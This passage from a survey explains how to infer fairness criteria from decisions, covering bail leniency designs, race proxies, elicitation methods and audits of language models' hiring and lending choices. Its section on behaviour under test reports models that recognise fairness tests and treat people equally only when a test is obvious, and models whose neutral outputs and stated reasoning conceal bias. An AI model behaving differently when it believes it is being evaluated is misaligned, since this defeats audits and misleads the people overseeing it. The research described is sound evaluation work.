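Economists can narrow the bounds when cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. If a court assigns defendants to bail judges this way, every judge sees a similar mix of people. A judge who released everyone would reveal how many defendants in each racial group would miss a court date or commit a new offence. No such judge exists, but the most lenient ones come close, and researchers can extrapolate from them.

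In an invented example, one judge releases 70% of defendants of one race, and 20% of those released misbehave. Another releases 80%, of whom 23% misbehave, and a third releases 90%, of whom 26% misbehave. If the trend continues in a straight line, 29% would misbehave under a judge who released everybody, so 71% are "qualified" for release.

Under the judge who releases 80% of defendants, 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6% of all defendants therefore go free and behave well. Dividing by 71% gives a true positive rate of 87%. Without the straight-line assumption, the observer can't tell how many of the 10% whom the most lenient judge detained would have misbehaved. The true positive rate could be anywhere from 80%, if none of them would have, to 92%, if all of them would have.

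*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applied this approach to 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The courts rotated judges through shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place had little influence over which judge they got. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing cases from the same court and period reduced the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

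The study then compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct. It averaged the gap in release rates among defendants who would commit misconduct if released and the gap among those who would not, weighting each by that group's share of all defendants. By the most conservative estimate, the average was 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap. Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero, so the judges as a whole did not satisfy it. The average alone does not show whether they satisfied equal opportunity, which concerns only defendants who would not commit misconduct.

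The estimate depends on the extrapolation and on the assumption that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. It measures the effects of the decisions, not the judges' intentions. The New York study found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017) had already used differences in leniency among judges in Miami and Philadelphia to run an outcome test.

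### Group membership

US lenders may collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally not for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Without it, an observer cannot calculate any group criterion directly. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the formula:

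P(race r | surname s, place g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum over all races r′ of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname belong to Group A and half to Group B. If 1% of all Group A members and 3% of all Group B members live in a neighbourhood, someone there with that surname has a 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25% chance of belonging to Group A. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), people use the method mostly in the United States, because few other places have the necessary tables of names and races.

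The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG estimates in the analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. But in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates and predictive parity are generally not identifiable from such proxies, even with unlimited data. They also show how to calculate every gap consistent with the data.

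A hypothetical lender accepts 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods. One neighbourhood has 95 applicants from Group A and 5 from Group B, and the other has the reverse. Between 45 and 50 of the people accepted in the first neighbourhood belong to Group A, as do between 0 and 5 of those accepted in the second. Group A's overall acceptance rate is therefore between 45% and 55%, and Group B's is 100% minus Group A's. The gap between the two rates could be up to 10 points in either direction. If the neighbourhoods were instead split 60/40, with opposite majorities, the gap could be up to 80 points.

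If the lender accepted everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the observer would know the gap exactly. Address data therefore makes it easy to catch a lender that discriminates by address, but not one that treats neighbours differently because of their race.

The standard BISG estimate gives a single figure instead of bounds by assuming that race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same surname and address. In the example where the lender accepts 50 people in each neighbourhood, the estimated gap is zero. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimates are biased unless a similar assumption holds, possibly after adjusting for other recorded characteristics. This is a problem for an observer trying to find out whether the lender treats neighbours differently by race, because the standard estimate assumes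 that it does not when they share a surname.

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 mortgage applications for which they knew applicants' actual race. Using only county and income as proxies, they got wide ranges that always included both the true gap and zero. They had no surnames, so they could not test BISG itself. The ranges were much narrower for a drug-dosing algorithm, where patients' genes predicted their race well.

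More accurate guesses about race are not always enough to measure approval gaps correctly. *STRATA* (2025) reports findings that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in wealthy neighbourhoods as White, and that proxy errors have distorted measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%. Such errors matter most when they depend on something related to who gets loans, such as wealth.

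### Information missing from the record

A loan officer may know things about an applicant that the observer does not. Measuring demographic parity or equal opportunity does not require that information, but recovering the lender's cut-offs does.

Suppose Group A's chance of repaying is 0.1 above the average at every income and Group B's is 0.1 below it, because of differences in savings that a lender sees but the record omits. If the lender accepts everyone with at least a 0.5 chance, it will accept Group A applicants at incomes where the average chance is at least 0.4, but Group B applicants only at incomes where it is at least 0.6. An observer who calculates chances from income alone will find cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 and conclude that the lender is harder on Group B, even though the lender used a single cut-off and never considered anyone's group.

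Repayment data could correct this mistake, because the borderline borrowers in both groups repay half the time. The problem is harder to detect when the missing information varies within a group. Suppose everyone with a certain file has an average repayment chance of 0.6. In Group A, the missing information doesn't change anyone's chance. In Group B, it separates the two-thirds who have a 0.45 chance from the third who have a 0.9 chance. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups accepts everyone in Group A and a third of Group B. Even if the observer knows the average is 0.6 in both groups, the lender seems to require more from Group B. Accepted people in Group B also repay 90% of the time, against 60% in Group A, so an outcome test would support the same wrong conclusion.

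The bail study gives a formula for how much unrecorded differences in risk distort a simple comparison of release rates. If judges treat people with the same misconduct potential alike, whatever their race, the formula reduces to the equalized-odds equation, in which the gap in acceptance rates is proportional to the gap in base rates. Subtracting the 4.2 points from New York's release gap leaves 2.6 points, which came from these differences in risk.

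Adjusting for everything in the file can introduce the opposite error. If judges give criminal records too much weight, and Black defendants have longer records, comparing only people with the same record will hide part of the disparity. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, type of crime and similar facts, their 4.2-point estimate fell by 0.7 points. An observer with a fuller record must still decide which facts to adjust for, and that depends on the fairness criterion.

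### Outcomes that the record gets wrong

Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all rely on the recorded outcome. In the bail study, misconduct included being arrested again, which depends partly on where the police patrol. In hiring data, the recorded outcome is often another decision, such as whether an employer invited someone to an interview.

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, treat recorded decisions as biased copies of the ones people deserved. They call the decision that a person deserves, given their actions, efforts or abilities, the "desert decision". Nobody observes it, but three assumptions make it possible to estimate how often each kind of person deserved acceptance:

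- The deserved decision does not depend on group membership among people who are otherwise alike.
- Unfairness works in one direction. Nobody in the disadvantaged group receives an undeserved acceptance, and nobody in the advantaged group receives an undeserved rejection.
- Some recorded variable helps predict what people deserve but has no effect on how unfairly the decision-maker treats them.

Let Group B be the disadvantaged group and let the extra variable be whether a résumé is of high or low quality. At each level of quality, let τ be the share of people who deserve acceptance. Let α be the share of deserving people in Group B whom the employer rejects, and β the share of undeserving people in Group A whom it accepts. Then:

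acceptance rate in Group A = τ + (1 − τ) × β

acceptance rate in Group B = τ × (1 − α)

Two groups and two levels of quality give four equations, with four unknowns: α, β and a value of τ for each level. Suppose an employer accepts these shares:

| | High-quality résumés | Low-quality résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 28% |
| Group B | 40% | 16% |

Discrimination reduces both of Group B's acceptance rates by the same proportion, so deserving people must be 40/16 = 2.5 times as common among high-quality résumés as among low-quality ones. Favouritism reduces both of Group A's rejection rates by the same proportion, so undeserving people must be 45/72 = 0.625 times as common among high-quality résumés as among low-quality ones. The only values of τ that fit are 50% for high-quality résumés and 20% for low-quality ones, which means that α is 20% and β is 10%.

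An observer who trusted these records could wrongly conclude that a fair employer was violating equal opportunity. If half of each group's résumés were high-quality, an employer that accepted exactly the deserving people would accept everyone in Group B whom the records count as qualified, but only 84% of those in Group A.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. The experimenters answered job advertisements with 4,870 invented résumés and randomly gave each one a Black-sounding or White-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Using résumé quality as the extra variable, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 1.61% of all decisions differed from the deserved ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85% to 2.36%.

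That overall figure barely depends on the new method. With names assigned at random, half from each group, the first two assumptions imply that the share of unfair decisions is half the gap in callback rates, or 1.6%. The résumé-quality variable helps separate discrimination from favouritism. Favouritism towards White-sounding names was close to zero for nearly everyone. Discrimination was concentrated in a cluster of 100 to 200 applicants, almost all for sales representative jobs. In that cluster, a deserving Black applicant had about a 60% chance of getting no callback.

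This finer result is less secure. Zhang and colleagues argue that quality could not have affected employers' unfairness because the résumés did not state their quality rating. But employers could see the experience, honours and skills behind the rating. If the rating still predicts who deserves a callback after accounting for the résumé's recorded details, it presumably reflects other details that employers saw, and they might have reacted to those details differently depending on the name. Zhang and colleagues found that mild violations of their assumptions changed the results little, but severe ones could change them substantially.

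The larger limitation for an observer trying to identify a fairness criterion is that the method assumes one from the start. It measures how far an employer departs from treating otherwise similar people alike. Zhang and colleagues' extended method could allow for an employer deliberately giving extra support to a disadvantaged group, but only if someone specified in advance how much support was legitimate.

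### Outcomes under both decisions

Some criteria depend on how the decision affects people. *FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) distinguishes counterfactuals about the decision, such as whether a defendant would reoffend if released, from counterfactuals about the protected attribute, such as how a judge would have treated the same defendant if they were of another race. Equal opportunity in lending already involves the first kind, because it depends on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Leniency designs can estimate how many would have.

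Principal fairness asks for more. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, sort people by what would happen to them under each possible decision and require equal treatment across groups within each type. They give an example with 500 defendants in each group:

| Type of defendant | Share of Group A | Share of Group B | Detention rate in both groups |
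|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend whatever the judge decides | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Would reoffend only if released | 28% | 32% | 50% |
| Would reoffend only if detained | 12% | 8% | 50% |
| Would not reoffend in either case | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness, because the detention rate for each type is the same in both groups. But the judge detains 50% of Group A and 44% of Group B, which violates demographic parity. Among people who actually reoffend, the judge detained 60% in Group A and 50% in Group B, so a comparison based on observed outcomes would also suggest unfairness.

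Nobody can both detain and release the same defendant, so nobody can observe a defendant's type. In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) prove that principal fairness is in general not identifiable from observational or experimental data, however much there is.

A lending example shows why. Half of the small businesses in each group have full order books, and a bank lends only to those. With a loan, 75% of them survive the year, and without one, 25% do. Among businesses with few orders, half survive either way. These averages have at least two explanations:

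- Loans never ruin a business. They save half of those with full order books and make no difference to the others. Every business that a loan would save gets one.
- Loans save some businesses and ruin others. They save 75% of those with full order books and ruin 25%. They also save half of those with few orders and ruin the other half. Only 60% of the businesses that a loan would save get one.

If the same explanation is true of both groups, the bank satisfies principal fairness. If the explanation differs between the groups, the bank fails by 40 percentage points among the businesses that a loan would save. The bank's records would be identical in both cases, and so would the results of an experiment that gave out loans at random.

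Imai and Jiang show that an observer can evaluate principal fairness under two further assumptions: that the decision never makes the outcome worse (in the bail case, that detention never causes anyone to reoffend), and that the record contains all the information behind the decision. Plecko and Bareinboim doubt that the first assumption holds in settings such as surgery, which can kill patients as well as save them. They propose benefit fairness, which requires equal treatment of people with the same expected benefit, an average that experiments can measure. The bank satisfies this criterion under both explanations, because a loan raises the survival rate by 50 percentage points for businesses with full order books and does not change it for the rest.

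### The facts that each criterion needs

Checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how the protected attribute affects the file and the decision, but not outcomes. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) examines nineteen causal criteria and notes that the quantities in them cannot always be computed from observational data, even with a causal diagram. The table lists what an observer needs, besides the decisions, to check each criterion in full. Where it lists outcomes, the outcome records must also be accurate.

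| Criterion | Group membership | Outcomes of accepted people | Outcomes of rejected people | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | No | No | None |
| Predictive parity | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Calibration within groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | The decision-maker's scores |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | No | No | The information behind the decision, and a causal model detailed enough to give each person's counterfactual decision |
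| Principal fairness | Yes | Yes, under both decisions | Yes, under both decisions | Each person's pair of outcomes, which nobody can observe, or assumptions that replace it |

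## What varied populations, questions and experiments add

Even with complete records, an observer could not have told which criterion the lender with two hundred applicants was following, because the cut-off lender, which has no fairness criterion, made the same decisions as the lenders that follow demographic parity and equal opportunity. To tell these lenders apart, an observer needs to see their decisions on different applicants or ask what they would decide about hypothetical ones.

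### A second population

Suppose Group A is unchanged and each lender again accepts the 50 people in Group A who have a 0.9 chance of repaying. Group A's acceptance rate is still 50%, and its true positive rate is still 45/60 = 75%. But Group B now has 30 applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying and 70 with a 0.2 chance, so 18 + 14 = 32 of them are qualified.

The cut-off lender, which accepts anyone with at least a 0.5 chance, accepts 30 people from Group B. The lender that follows demographic parity must match Group A's 50%, so it accepts 20 more. The lender that follows equal opportunity must accept 75% of the 32 qualified people, which is 24. The best 30 applicants include only 18 of them, so the lender must accept 6/0.2 = 30 more applicants to reach the other six.

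| Lender | Accepted in Group B | Acceptance rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 30 at 0.6 | 30% | 18/32 = 56% |
| Demographic parity | 30 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.2 | 50% | (18 + 4)/32 = 69% |
| Equal opportunity | 30 at 0.6 and 30 at 0.2 | 60% | (18 + 6)/32 = 75% |

Equal acceptance rates produced equal true positive rates in the original population, but they no longer do because the new Group B has a different mix of good and bad risks.

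These figures assume that the lenders don't change their decisions about Group A. With a loss parameter of 0.4, all three would choose not to. At 0.5, the equal-opportunity lender would lose less by lowering its true positive rate to 56% in both groups. It would then accept 30 people from Group B and 37 or 38 from Group A, so an observer who looked only at Group B would mistake it for the cut-off lender.

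A second population can therefore separate criteria that agree on the first, if the decision-maker's aims stay fixed. A lender that accepted 50 people from the old Group B and 30 from the new one might have no fairness criterion, or it might have followed demographic parity and then dropped the policy. Even when aims stay fixed, a lender with enough money for exactly 50 loans per group would match the demographic-parity lender in both populations, and the observer would need groups of unequal size to distinguish them. FairIRL's transfer tests also used new populations, but to test weights already learned, not to choose between rival explanations.

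### Choosing the questions

An observer who can question a lender can ask about hypothetical applicants instead of waiting for the right people to apply. In active questioning, the observer chooses each question based on the earlier answers. To find the loss parameter c, the observer could first ask whether the lender would accept someone with a 0.5 chance of repaying. If it would, c is at most 0.5, and the next question is about a 0.25 chance. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so six questions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01. Under the favourable assumptions of inverse decision theory, an observer who only watched would need 369 decisions for the same precision.

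Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, use this kind of search to recover a fairness standard. Their method shows someone the error rates of two decision policies and asks which policy is better. For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, it assumes that the person prefers whichever policy has the lower cost:

cost = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × false negative rate + a₂ × false positive rate) + λ × (b₁ × gap in false negative rates + b₂ × gap in false positive rates)

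The false negative rate is the share of qualified people rejected, so its gap between groups is the same size as the gap in true positive rates. Someone who cares only about equal opportunity has a b₂ of zero, and someone who cares about equalized odds has positive values for both b₁ and b₂. The number λ sets how much fairness matters relative to errors. The method finds the weights in three stages:

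1. For a₁ and a₂, it offers policies that have the same error rates in both groups. All the gaps are zero, so the answers depend only on the weights for errors.
2. For b₁ and b₂, it offers policies that accept everyone or reject everyone in one group, and varies the error rates in the other. This fixes which group has the higher rate of each error, so the gaps no longer involve absolute values and the same search works again.
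3. For λ, it offers policies that decide at random in one group, and varies the error rates in the other until it has narrowed down the trade-off.

If there are q kinds of error and m groups, and the search stops at a tolerance of ε, the number of questions grows in proportion to:

- q × log(1/ε) for the error weights
- m(m − 1)/2 × q × log(1/ε) for the fairness weights
- log(1/ε) for the trade-off

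Because of the logarithm, halving the tolerance adds a fixed number of questions instead of doubling the total. The total is still large for a human respondent. By the formula Hiranandani and colleagues give for their experiments, two groups and yes-or-no decisions require about 550 comparisons at their tolerance of 0.001, and about 250 at 0.05. All their respondents were simulated, and the method closely recovered the respondents' weights. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the approach to costs that include squares and products of the rates, and proves a minimum number of questions that any such method needs.

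The questions might be hard to answer as well as numerous. Few people will have a settled view on whether a lender that accepts everyone in Group B should make slightly more mistakes in Group A. The cost formula also leaves out demographic parity, because acceptance rates depend on base rates as well as error rates. This is a serious omission, given what people chose in an experiment that included demographic parity.

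### Which criterion people's choices fit

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) had paid online participants choose the more discriminatory of two equally accurate algorithms for predicting crime or skin cancer. Each test showed both algorithms' predictions for ten invented people, along with each person's race, gender and true outcome.

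The researchers started by treating four criteria as equally likely. After each answer, they raised the probability of the criteria that made the answer likely and lowered that of the others. Suppose someone following demographic parity would choose the first algorithm 70% of the time, and someone following any of the other three criteria would choose it 30%. If a participant chooses it, the probability of demographic parity rises from 25% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 44%. Two more answers like that would raise it to 81%.

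Most tests are less informative, so a program picked the next one from a pool of 9,262 by calculating which was likely to separate the remaining candidates best. In simulations, about 20 tests chosen this way were enough to identify a participant's criterion, against at least 600 chosen at random. Each participant took at most 20. There were 100 participants for each scenario, and the researchers counted a match when one criterion's probability passed 80%:

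| Criterion | Crime prediction | Cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates (the same condition as predictive parity) | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates (the formula for equal opportunity) | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues had predicted that most people would want equal false positive or false negative rates in crime prediction and equal accuracy in medicine. Demographic parity may have matched people's choices better instead because it is the easiest criterion to check by eye, as it doesn't require comparing predictions with outcomes. To test this, the researchers calculated all four measures and showed them to another 20 people per scenario. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 people for crime, but only 9 of the 20 for cancer,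 so ease of calculation may explain part of the medical result.

The probabilities compare only the four listed criteria, so a participant using a fifth could still have been confidently matched to one of them. The method seems reasonably resistant to this error, since the researchers could not confidently classify most participants after removing demographic parity from the list and adding other criteria. The participants were younger and much more liberal than the US population, but conservatives' choices fitted demographic parity almost as often as liberals' did (74% against 80% for crime).

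A separate survey offered people three algorithms, ranging from one that was 99% accurate for men and 89% for women to one that was 86% accurate for both. People put more weight on accuracy when the algorithm predicted skin cancer than when it predicted the severity of flu. An observer comparing decisions from two settings therefore cannot assume that the decision-maker's aims are the same in both, because the stakes may differ.

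### Stated and practised principles

The participants judged algorithms and did not decide anyone's case. A loan officer might sincerely call unequal acceptance rates discriminatory and still approve loans with a single cut-off. If following a criterion means continuing to meet it in one's decisions, that officer follows no fairness criterion, whatever their answers suggest. The answers are better evidence of what the officer would endorse. Laidlaw and Russell also warn that people can choose differently from a description than from experience, so their answers to abstract comparisons may be a biased guide to their preferences.

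Researchers can compare stated principles with choices more easily in language models than in people, because they can query a model as often as they like. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), models that chose between would-be immigrants stated principles of non-discrimination, but favoured people in specialist professions more strongly than human respondents did. These statements and choices can be consistent, because a principle against racial or gender discrimination allows choices based on occupation.

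Models are more clearly inconsistent when they divide up goods. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the fairest way to divide several items. The models rarely proposed the most equal division, and more often chose one that was envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share. When the researchers offered a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal one. Hosseini and Khanna note that devising a division may take complex reasoning, so part of the difference could reflect ability rather than principle.

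Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, found that the question can determine the criterion. Models played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and said whether their share was acceptable or whether they would swap it for someone else's. Another model then read the written reasoning of three of them and labelled the criterion in each answer. These were the commonest ones for divisions that were not envy-free:

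| What the model saw | Question | Commonest reasoning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own share | Is it acceptable? | Proportionality: is it at least a quarter of the total value? | 75–100% |
| Everyone's share | Is it acceptable? | Proportionality | 28–47% |
| Everyone's share, and what the others think of theirs | Is it acceptable? | Envy-freeness | 56–95% |
| Everyone's share | Would you swap? | Its own gain | 65–97% |

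When the division was envy-free, the models' written reasoning mostly cited that fact, whichever question was asked. These criteria concern individuals' shares rather than rates for groups, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Still, the pattern makes it risky to assume that a criterion inferred from one kind of question will hold for another.

### Applications that differ only in the protected attribute

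To test directly how employers or lenders treat different groups, researchers send them pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name. The résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan is one example. Kline, Rose and Walters ran a larger and more recent experiment, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively White names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses this experiment as its model.

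Since nothing else in the file differs systematically, such a gap must come from the name. Past decisions often cannot provide this information, as in Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios.

The test detects any direct use of the attribute, even use that makes predictions more accurate. In the population where Group A's chance of repaying is 0.1 above average at every income and Group B's is 0.1 below, a lender with a single cut-off of 0.5 would accept Group A applicants at incomes where the average chance is at least 0.4, but Group B applicants only where it is at least 0.6. Between those two income levels, applicants with the same income would get different answers depending on their group. The lender that follows demographic parity passes the test because accepting the top half of each group means accepting everyone above the same income. A lender that looks only at income also passes. A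 pass therefore doesn't show that the decision-maker ignores the attribute, because the lender following demographic parity uses it twice, once to predict repayment and once to cancel the effect.

Paired applications also can't establish whether a decision-maker is counterfactually fair, and can even give the opposite result. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer charges extra for red cars. It passes the paired test because it quotes the same price for the same red car whatever the owner's race, but it is not counterfactually fair. The corrected insurer, which subtracts the influence of race on car colour, is counterfactually fair but fails the paired test, because its price for the same red car depends on the owner's race.

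Paired applications hold the rest of the file fixed, while counterfactual fairness lets it change as it would have if the applicant had belonged to another group. No experiment on files can show what those changes would be, and even randomly assigning people to groups would leave the correlation in Silva's example undetermined. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses "counterfactual invariance" for the narrower requirement that a model behave the same way when only the demographic wording of a prompt changes. Other work calls this narrower requirement counterfactual fairness. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, defines counterfactual fairness as the same output for inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute, so the red-car insurer would count as fair.

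Changing details linked to group membership can reveal differences in treatment that a test changing only names would miss. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), four small open models assessed 8,373 real mortgage applications twice, once with the property in a mostly White neighbourhood and once in a mostly minority one. Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. But the observer still has to decide whether a lender should be allowed to consider the neighbourhood, and would need a causal model to say where a particular applicant would have lived if they had belonged to a different group.

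### Which criterion language models' decisions fit

Gao and colleagues had 14 language models act as hiring managers and gave each one 24,024 pairs of applications. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The models released from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

Small average gaps can hide many reversed decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions about the two applicants in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The later models did so in between 547 and 3,643 pairs, or 2% to 15% of the total. A model could therefore have nearly equal acceptance rates and still fail the requirement that each individual get the same decision under either name. Finding out how many of these reversals were due to race would also require pairs with two names from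 the same group, since a model may respond to other features of a name.

Paired tests are poorly suited to distinguishing the group criteria from one another. Both groups submit the same applications, so they have the same base rate, and a model that ignores names satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all at once. Data about real people can separate the criteria. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reports how a language model with no examples to learn from classified people in three standard datasets, and compares it with an ordinary trained model. These are the gaps between men and women, in percentage points:

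| Data | Acceptance rate, language model | True positive rate, language model | Acceptance rate, ordinary model | True positive rate, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes | 26.2 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| COMPAS | 23.6 | 14.9 | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Credit | 8.7 | 19.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The language model's decisions fit neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity on the first two datasets. On the credit data, they would count as meeting demographic parity under the common ten-point tolerance. These results are compatible with the small gaps in paired tests, because a model can accept one sex more often based on the rest of the file even if names don't affect its decisions.

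How closely decisions fit a fairness criterion depends on how the gap between groups is measured. *FairLens* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found average gaps in adverse decisions of only 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points by gender, race and age. But one model made adverse healthcare decisions for 0.1% of Asian people and 0.9% of Black people, which is a gap of 0.8 percentage points even though the rate for Black people was nine times as high.

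There is also reason not to expect a language model to follow a group criterion. A model that receives one application at a time, with no memory of the others, has no information about either group's acceptance rate. If it accepts Group B's applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying and rejects those with a 0.2 chance, it will do the same whoever else applies. It would therefore accept 50 people from the original Group B and 30 from the new one, like the cut-off lender. Its decisions can satisfy demographic parity in one population, but somebody would have to adjust the model or give it information about the other applicants to maintain parity in others.

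Matching outputs also do not show how a model reached them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave an open model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically White or typically Black. The model satisfied parity, with no racial gap in its approval rates. Inside the model, however, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer, and artificially strengthening it in the middle layers could reverse nearly all decisions of certain kinds. Parity also failed under some other wordings of the prompt, which produced substantial bias against Black names without instructing the model to discriminate.

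### Behaviour under test and in use

A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a fairness test. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. In the obvious tests, the requests were identical except for the names. In the disguised tests, the people's circumstances differed too, and Lukk balanced names and circumstances across many prompts to still be able to estimate the effect of the names.

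| | Obvious test | Disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits by the median model, race | 100% | 2% |
| Equal splits by the median model, gender | 100% | 28% |
| Average gap between racial groups | $36 | $121 |
| Average gap between men and women | $25 | $102 |

The fall in equal splits is weak evidence of bias, because people in different circumstances may deserve different amounts. The dollar gaps are more relevant, but they average the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Chance variation alone would make that average positive, and it increases when the requests differ. Lukk offers several explanations for the equal splits, including that models recognize the test and that equal treatment is correct when only a name differs.

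Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, followed this up with 40,726 requests to five newer models about hiring, lending and medical triage. When asked an open question about a request's purpose, the models identified obvious tests as fairness tests 89% of the time and disguised ones 2% of the time. Yet the disguised tests uncovered no clear bias. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The models also ranked applicants equally when their files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so equal treatment in obvious tests is not specific to race.

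The study could have missed small effects, especially in lending and triage, and it used only 12 basic applications in each field. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least as large as any measured effect of race. An observer who always listed Group A first could mistake this order effect for a preference for Group A.

Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts short, and longer ones can change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took hiring prompts on which several models showed little bias and added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to interview only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt also told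 the model not to discriminate. The models justified their decisions in neutral terms, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

An observer can test many such variations more efficiently by choosing the queries actively. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports that this measures a model's fairness gap with fewer queries than standard sampling, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites up to a 40-fold reduction. But the researchers in all these studies wrote the prompts themselves. To learn how a bank's model behaves in use, an observer would do better to resubmit the bank's actual requests, with all their instructions and attached documents, changing only the applicant's group.

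## What this means for learning norms from demonstrations

A bank could train a system to replace its loan officers, using their past decisions as demonstrations. Some applicants will differ from those in the demonstrations, and the system's decisions about them will depend on which fairness criterion it has inferred.

Suppose the demonstrations are the decisions about the two hundred applicants, and the bank then uses the learner in a town with the second population. In that town, only 30 people in Group B have a 0.6 chance of repaying, and 70 have a 0.2 chance. With a loss parameter of 0.4, the learner accepts 30 people from Group B if it has inferred a simple cut-off, 50 if it has inferred demographic parity, and 60 if it has inferred equal opportunity. Testing the learner on the original applicants would not expose a wrong inference, because all three principles give the same decisions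 for them.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that the same behaviour is usually optimal under many different rewards. They suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives, and FairIRL does a version of this by searching for the widest margin. This method selects a reward, but a wide margin is not evidence that the lender wants what that reward describes.

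Some of the ambiguity never matters. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), changing the scale of a reward doesn't affect the best behaviour, but other changes do, though perhaps only in situations the expert never faced. For example, doubling every weight in a lender's reward doesn't change its decisions, while doubling only the weight on fairness might.

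Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a demonstrator with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the learner needs to work out from the reward, such as the best set of decisions. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

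The cut-off lender, the demographic-parity lender and the equal-opportunity lender have different rewards but produce the same data. If the bank only wants to automate decisions about more applicants of the same four kinds, in the same proportions, all three rewards lead to the same decisions, so the bank doesn't need to know which is right. In the new town, they lead to different decisions. They also lead to different explanations if a regulator asks the bank why it refused someone.

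Skalse and colleagues prove that a demonstrator's optimal behaviour always contains enough information to work out optimal behaviour in the same environment. But they assume the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every situation, and the loan officers never faced the new Group B.

### What a second environment adds

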